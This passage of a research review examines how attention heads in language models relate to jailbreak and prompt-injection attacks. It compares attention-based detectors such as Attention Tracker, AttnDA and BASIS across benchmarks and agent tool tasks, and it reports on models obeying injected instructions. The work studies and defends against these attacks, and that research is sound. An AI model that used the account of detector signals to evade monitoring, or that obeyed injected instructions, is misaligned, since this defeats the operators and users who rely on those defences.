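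In Llama 2, jailbreak prompts reduced the combined score of the eight strongest heads. This comes close to explaining how the attacks work, but the score uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish a head that pushes towards refusal from one that pushes away from it. It also doesn't show whether a head's contribution fell because its attention moved or because it copied something different. One type of attack raised one head's score while the total fell.

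Huang and colleagues report that their important heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas those of Zhou and colleagues are mainly in early layers. The two results may be compatible, because a head near the end of the model can write directly along the refusal direction, while an early head can supply information that later heads need without writing along that direction. Measuring only direct contributions would miss the early head.

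If refusal depends on a few heads, spreading it over more of them might make a model harder to attack. Huang and colleagues trained four models on 256 harmful requests while randomly switching off half the heads in each layer, so that the models could not rely on a small group of heads. They also trained on harmless requests with all heads working. Before this training, four types of automated attack produced harmful replies 38% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was at most 2% in three models and between about 1% and 21% in Qwen2. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 79% to 81% in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

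The retrained models were compared with the original models. Comparing them with copies that had the same extra training but with all heads switched on would show how much of the improvement came from spreading refusal over more heads and how much came from the extra refusal training itself.

### Punctuation as a store of information

Template tokens may be important partly because they come last. Punctuation marks occur throughout a prompt, so researchers can use them to study whether formatting tokens also store information in other positions. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

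They then set the vectors at full stops and question marks to zero in one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, the punctuation was necessary in that layer. In the opposite test, they kept only the punctuation vectors and set all others to zero. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation was sufficient.

| Model | Parameters | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
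| GPT-2 | 124 million | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 billion | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | None |

In the upper layers of GPT-2, the punctuation marks contained everything the model needed to answer. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them, so other tokens must have held the same information.

The position of the question mark may explain part of the GPT-2 result. In the example it is the last token of the prompt, and a model with a causal mask computes its answer from the last position, so the relevant information has to be there by the upper layers, whatever the token is. The full stops are better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another prompt, then asked about a fact that appeared only in that other prompt. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the answers matched the other prompt most often when the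 vector was replaced in layer 4. DeepSeek's match rate jumped from about 20% to about 60% in that layer, then dropped back. The replacement had little effect in Gemma.

Limited evidence suggests that punctuation can carry safety information too. Leong and colleagues added a quotation mark to the end of one harmful and one harmless request and traced the effect of patches in Gemma 2 2B. Patching the quotation mark in the middle layers had a large effect on refusal, much like patching the template tokens that followed it. They suggest that a prompt ending in such a token extends the template region. They tested only one pair of prompts, and the results from the three small models suggest that the role of punctuation may differ greatly between models.

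### How far the causal evidence reaches

Interventions can show whether attention weights affect an attack's outcome, which observation alone can't. In the suffix experiments, cutting a few large attention weights made most attacks fail, so those weights helped cause the attacks' success.

A token's causal role doesn't make its attention weight a good predictor, though. Every reply starts from the last template token, so interfering with that token can change the response to any prompt, harmful or harmless. The attention weights there might still be identical in successful and failed attacks. To test whether the weights affect the outcome, researchers could take a successful and a failed attack with the same formatting and swap only their attention weights on the template tokens, leaving the value vectors unchanged. If the outcomes also swapped, the weights would be responsible. None of the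 experiments here made this swap.

Another limitation is that nearly all the models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and even within that range they differ in where attention goes when a request is harmful. Larger models may spread refusal over more attention heads or rely less on the template. A model that reasons before answering could also reconsider a request after the template region, so the information stored in that region might matter less.

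The knockout and suppression experiments also depend on the type of attack. A searched suffix is a separate block of text directly before the template, so researchers can block its path to the template without altering the request. In a poem that makes a harmful request, the same words form both the request and the attack, so blocking their path to the template would remove both. The evidence that hijacking causes jailbreaks therefore applies to searched suffixes in three fairly small models, and can't simply be extended to attacks that work through literary style.

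## Attention-based attack detectors on new data

Detectors can test the attention signal more widely than interventions on a few small models, because researchers can run them on prompts unlike those they were built on. If an injected instruction generally draws a model's attention away from its task, a detector that measures this shift should also work on new tasks, longer documents and newer models. If it fails there, the shift may be specific to the original prompts. Most of these detectors target prompt injection, so they compare attention to the application's instruction with attention to the data and do not measure attention to formatting.

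### Attention Tracker and the distraction effect

Hung and colleagues found that, on ordinary prompts, certain heads in Llama 3 8B directed much of their attention from the last position to the instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, those heads attended to the injection instead. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. If a bookshop's chatbot were told to summarise customer reviews, such a head would normally attend to that instruction, but would shift to an injected instruction about pancakes in one of the reviews.

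The detector Attention Tracker flags a prompt if the focus score, the selected heads' average attention to the instruction, is below a threshold. The head selection used simple generated sentences with and without an injection. With a margin of k = 4 standard deviations on each side, the selection rule kept about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3, roughly three of 1,024.

The choice of heads strongly affects AUROC. With all heads included, Llama 3's AUROC on one benchmark was 0.82. It rose to 0.91 at k = 2 and 0.99 at k = 3 and k = 4, then fell to 0.87 at k = 5, where about one head remains.

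Hung and colleagues tested the detector on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, combines five language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, with four types of attack. The detector's AUROC on it was 0.99 or 1.00 for every model. On the second benchmark, a collection of prompts from the company deepset, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99. Two commercial text classifiers were less consistent. One scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on deepset, and the other scored 0.69 and 0.90.

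The deepset prompts come without an instruction, so Hung and colleagues supplied one that told the model to say a meaningless string, much like the instruction they had used to select the heads. This made the test more similar to the selection data. With other instructions, the AUROC for the smallest model ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, so the similarity may have helped but wasn't essential.

### Are stronger attacks more distracting?

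The labels in both benchmarks mark whether a prompt contains an attack, not whether the model obeyed it, so the AUROCs measure detection and don't show whether attention can predict an attack's success. But Hung and colleagues also claim that success correlates directly with distraction. They summed the attention to the instruction over all heads for several types of attack, and found lower totals for the types that succeeded more often.

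This comparison is between types of attack, so it has only a handful of data points. The types also differ in length. One combines the added text of three others, and longer additions would dilute attention to the instruction even if they had no other effect.

A difference in attention between attack types also may not help predict whether an individual prompt will succeed. Suppose one type of attack succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the instruction a 0.10 share of attention, while another succeeds 40% of the time and leaves it 0.20. If every prompt of a given type has the same share, we can use attention to identify the type, but not to tell which prompts of that type succeed. Predicting individual outcomes from attention requires comparing successes with failures within each type, which this analysis doesn't do.

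### Long documents

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Attention Tracker with a fixed threshold on six collections of harmless prompts. The detector raised no false alarms on the four collections of short texts, but flagged 99% and 98% of the prompts in the two collections of long ones. These results, on much longer texts than Hung and colleagues used, contradict their report that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly.

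The detector missed between 53% and 100% of the attacks in the collections of short prompts and none in the collections of long prompts, where it flagged almost everything. At that threshold, it largely separated long prompts from short ones, an effect that dilution alone would produce.

A better threshold solves only part of the problem. *AttnTrace* (2025) used one of the same collections, in which the texts average about 11,000 words, and set the threshold using attacks on those long texts. The false alarm rate fell to 13%, but the detector missed 64% of attacks of the same type used to set the threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across attack types. Where it was low, the focus scores of attacks and harmless texts overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them cleanly.

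Shortening the text restored much of Attention Tracker's ability to detect attacks. *AttnTrace* includes a method for finding the passages that contributed most to a model's reply. When Attention Tracker received only the top three 100-word passages, its AUROC was at least 0.95 for every type of attack. The scores had overlapped mainly because of the other text in the document. This approach needs a finished reply, so it can't stop the model from producing a bad one.

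### Agents that use tools

Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, models that carry out a task in several steps and call tools such as email search or bank record lookup. These tools return long, structured outputs, and an attacker may have written part of them. Kawasaki and Lee (October 2026) tested Attention Tracker on three sets of such tasks: the banking and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo; InjecAgent, which covers a range of tools; and LLMail-Inject, which has attacks on a simulated email assistant. They treated the user's request as the instruction and the tool's output as the data.

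The models were the same five as in the original study. Kawasaki and Lee again selected the heads using simple generated sentences and ran their corrected version of the code. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

| Model | deepset | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
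| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The detector still worked on deepset, so the poor results on AgentDojo are unlikely to come from a mistake in reproducing it. AgentDojo's prompts were much longer than deepset's, and in Llama 3 the focus scores of its harmless and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure to the length and structure of the tool outputs, but their test doesn't separate the two. Padding deepset's prompts to the length of AgentDojo's would show how much of the failure is due to length alone.

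The AgentDojo results are also imprecise, because the banking tasks supplied only 25 cases and the chat tasks 26. Even if the test included all 51 and half were attacks, a detector that guessed at random would score between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of such tests. Every model except Gemma scored within that range. Qwen2's 0.39 is therefore no evidence that attacks raise the focus score, and the test could easily have missed a weak signal in the other models.

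InjecAgent has 992 attacks but only 16 harmless cases, so moving one harmless case from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by about 0.06. LLMail-Inject has 272 cases of each kind, but it originally contained only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee made the harmless emails by having GPT-4o-mini delete the injected text. The attacked emails are therefore longer than their harmless versions, and dilution alone could account for some of the 0.89.

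### A separate weight for every head

Attention Tracker gives each selected head the same weight and ignores the rest. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, uses all the heads and learns a weight for each. It starts from the ratio version of the focus score, calculated for each head separately. Leaving out a small term that stabilises the calculation, the score is

$$g=\sum_{\ell,h}w_{\ell,h}\,r_{\ell,h},\qquad w_{\ell,h}=\frac{\mu_{\text{attack}}-\mu_{\text{normal}}}{v_{\text{attack}}+v_{\text{normal}}}$$

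where r is the head's ratio, and μ and v are its mean and variance in the training data. A higher g means that the prompt is more likely to be an attack.

Suppose one head's ratio averages 0.80 on harmless prompts and 0.60 on attacks, with a variance of 0.01 for each. Its weight is −0.20/0.02, or −10. Another head's ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.50 under attack, with a variance of 0.005 for each, so its weight is +10. A typical harmless prompt scores −4 and a typical attack −1. Attention Tracker would discard both heads, because the first varies too much to meet the k = 4 rule and the second's ratio rises under attack instead of falling.

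For each dataset, Kawasaki and Lee trained both detectors on one part and tested them on the rest and on the other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the model's final-layer vectors. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Training and test data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA | Final-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Same dataset, average of four | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
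| Other datasets, tested on AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Different datasets, average of 12 pairs | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Within AgentDojo, the new weights improved the detector from nearly useless to good, with AttnDA scoring 0.94 and Attention Tracker 0.62. Resampling the test cases gave AttnDA's score a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.00, though this doesn't account for the uncertainty from training on so few cases. The advantage is less certain on other datasets. When Kawasaki and Lee trained on AgentDojo and tested on those, AttnDA's intervals always included Attention Tracker's score.

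The learned weights help explain the difference. In Qwen2, heads whose ratio rises under attack accounted for 1.3% of the total squared weight on deepset and none on LLMail-Inject, but 27% on AgentDojo. The weights learned on AgentDojo were nearly unrelated to those from the other datasets, with cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17, where 1 means the same pattern. Weights learned from repeated samples of AgentDojo's training data had an average similarity of 0.80, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch. But about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign, and Kawasaki and Lee don't interpret individual heads.

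Even so, AttnDA trained on AgentDojo worked fairly well on the other datasets, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. The deepset and LLMail-Inject datasets are easier because almost every head's ratio drops during an attack, so many sets of weights can separate the attacks. AgentDojo needs a more specific combination of weights, which a detector doesn't learn from the easier datasets.

*Heads of Security* (2026) also found heads whose attention shifts in opposite directions. The study added learned gates to the attention heads of GPT-OSS-20B to make the model resist injections. Attention in most heads then shifted away from untrusted content, but in a minority it shifted towards that content, and the paper presents evidence that this minority helps the model recognise attacks.

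### Newer models, with success and failure kept apart

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey compared Attention Tracker with four other ways of reading a model's internal state. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 harmless ones for each model. Every prompt had the same layout, with a trusted task followed by external content, so a detector couldn't recognise attacks by their template.

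They also recorded which attacks worked. An automated judge compared each reply with the injected instruction in two separate passes, and unclear or disputed cases went to a further review. Merely quoting or translating the instruction didn't count as obeying it. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. None of the detectors used this information in training.

The other methods include the residual-stream probe of Zou and colleagues, which Gupta and Tembey trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones using the last token's vector. An exposure probe, trained on AgentDojo, detects whether an agent has just read an injection. A role probe measures how closely the model's representation of the external content resembles that of a system message. The Jacobian lens translates internal vectors into words the model may be about to use, and a classifier then checks for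 attack-related ones. This method also uses the start of the reply, so it can't serve purely as a forecast.

The table gives AUROCs against the same harmless prompts, first for the successful attacks and then for the failed ones.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
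| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Residual-stream probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both models, and the residual-stream probe was best at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the probe responds to the model's recognition of an injected instruction, which can also help the model reject it. Attention Tracker measures whether information from the external content reaches the position where the reply begins, and the model needs that information to obey the injection.

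Across all attacks, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. These figures depend on the share of attacks that succeed. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.949 for successful attacks and 0.691 for failed ones. The same detector can therefore score very differently on two benchmarks because one contains weaker attacks.

The results suggest that attention could help forecast whether an attack will succeed, but they don't measure this directly, because each comparison is with harmless prompts. Attention Tracker's average attack score, which is 1 minus the focus score, was 0.81 for successful attacks on Qwen and 0.48 for failed ones. The two groups may also differ in wording, length or type of attack. On Gemma, Gupta and Tembey replaced 234 failed attacks with successful versions, made by adding text according to a fixed recipe. These make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma,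 so the detector may partly be responding to the recipe. Such versions make up only 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen, too few to explain most of the gap between its two scores.

### Probes trained on success

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, directly compared successful and failed injections. They tested six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four short tasks, such as translation and sentiment classification. For every head, they calculated the same ratio as Kawasaki and Lee before the model began its reply. They trained one probe to detect whether an attack was present and another, using only attacks, to predict whether an attack would succeed.

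Both Attention Tracker and the presence probe detected attacks with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. When Qin and colleagues used the presence probe's score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success. The two probes also relied on largely different attention heads. In Qwen3 8B, the presence probe typically used about 10 heads, while the success probe used 100 to 300, some of which gave the instruction more attention when the attack succeeded.

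This is strong evidence that attention can predict whether an injection will succeed, though other differences between prompts could contribute to the result. Qin and colleagues used six versions of each application's instruction, ranging from a plain version to one with repeated safeguards. A probe might learn to predict that attacks on heavily protected instructions will fail, and it could identify those instructions by the extra attention that longer instructions receive.

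Their results for the plain instruction alone are evidence against this being the main explanation. In sentiment classification, 178 of 500 attacks on Qwen3 8B succeeded. The complete system, which combines the two probes, caught 170 of them and wrongly flagged 40 of the 322 that failed. The instruction was the same throughout, so the system couldn't have used it to predict which attacks would succeed. It could still have used the type of attack, if some types nearly always succeed. The presence probe worked on types of attack absent from its training data, but Qin and colleagues don't report the same test for the success probe.

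Qin and colleagues also averaged the success probe's predictions to estimate how vulnerable each combination of model, task and instruction was. Across 144 combinations, this robustness score had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual success rate. They had trained the probes on labelled attacks against the same models and tasks, so the average prediction should be close to the success rate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that attention can rank unfamiliar models by susceptibility.

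Qin and colleagues' perfect detection scores contrast with Gupta and Tembey's results. In Qin and colleagues' study, at least 322 of the 500 attacks on sentiment classification failed with the plain instruction, yet Attention Tracker detected them all. In Gupta and Tembey's, it performed poorly on failed attacks against the newer Qwen and Gemma models. The detector can therefore work well even when most attacks fail. The difference in prompts is a more likely explanation, since Qin and colleagues used a few standard types of attack on short tasks, while Gupta and Tembey used a much more varied collection. But the models also differ, so neither study isolates the cause.

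### Attention to the system prompt

*AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) applied a similar idea to jailbreaks. A small model reads a system prompt that warns against harmful requests or attempts to override instructions, followed by the user's message. The detector records the final layer's attention from the first generated token to each token of the system prompt. With 20 system prompt tokens and 32 heads, this gives 640 numbers. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) uses them to label the message.

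The detector's training data included 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless prompts. The test data included 269 known jailbreaks, 577 new ones that a system of language models had developed from known ones, and 2,000 ordinary search questions. The detection threshold was set so that more than 99% of the flagged prompts were real jailbreaks.

| Detector | F1, known jailbreaks | F1, new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
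| Attention in Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention in Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Best classifier using text embeddings | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 with safety training, used as a detector | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At that precision, an F1 of 0.86 means the detector caught about 76% of the jailbreaks, and an F1 of 0.62 means it caught about 45%. Phi-2's score did not fall on the new jailbreaks, while the best text-based score did. But the new jailbreaks were variants of known ones, and Siska and Sankaran chose each model's system prompt from 15 candidates based on its results on the new jailbreaks.

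The choice of harmless prompts is another reason for caution, because a classifier may separate elaborate jailbreaks from short search questions without detecting anything specific to an attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined this problem in 18 datasets, merging two for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset is often enough to give the right label. When the study held out one whole dataset at a time, probes on internal vectors did substantially worse. Long, elaborate but harmless instructions would be a better comparison for the jailbreaks.

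The method is also tied to one model and one system prompt. Siska and Sankaran found no clear signal in Phi-3.5-mini, which, unlike Phi-2, has safety training. Changing the system prompt means regenerating the training data. The detector also doesn't indicate whether a chatbot will comply with a jailbreak, because the labels mark attempts whether or not they succeed, and the small model may be screening messages for a different chatbot.

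### Threshold, heads or signal

A badly chosen threshold explains many of Attention Tracker's false alarms on long documents, but not its poor AUROC on AgentDojo, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The main problem on AgentDojo is how the detector selects and combines attention heads. When Kawasaki and Lee trained both methods on AgentDojo, the heads' attention contained enough information for an AUROC of 0.94, but Attention Tracker's rule reached only 0.62. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also criticises Attention Tracker for discarding most of the attention data. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) learns how much weight to give each head and each token of the reply, instead of taking a plain average.

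Even with better weights, a detector needs suitable training data, since AttnDA averaged only 0.64 on AgentDojo when trained on other datasets. The distraction effect appears in short prompts with an obvious injection, but it isn't a universal sign of an attack. In Qwen2, different heads were informative in simple prompts and agent tasks, and some heads changed direction. The classifier that used final-layer vectors transferred even less well, so this problem isn't unique to attention.

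A detector trained only on attacks and plain text learns to separate text with instructions from text without them, so it may also flag instructions that help the user. Changing the heads or threshold will not fix this. Jia and colleagues give the example of a writing assistant whose grammar tool returns advice to simplify a sentence, which is an instruction within the data but serves the user's task. They found that harmful and helpful instructions can produce similar attention patterns, and that their detector identified attacks more accurately when they trained it to treat helpful instructions as a separate class.
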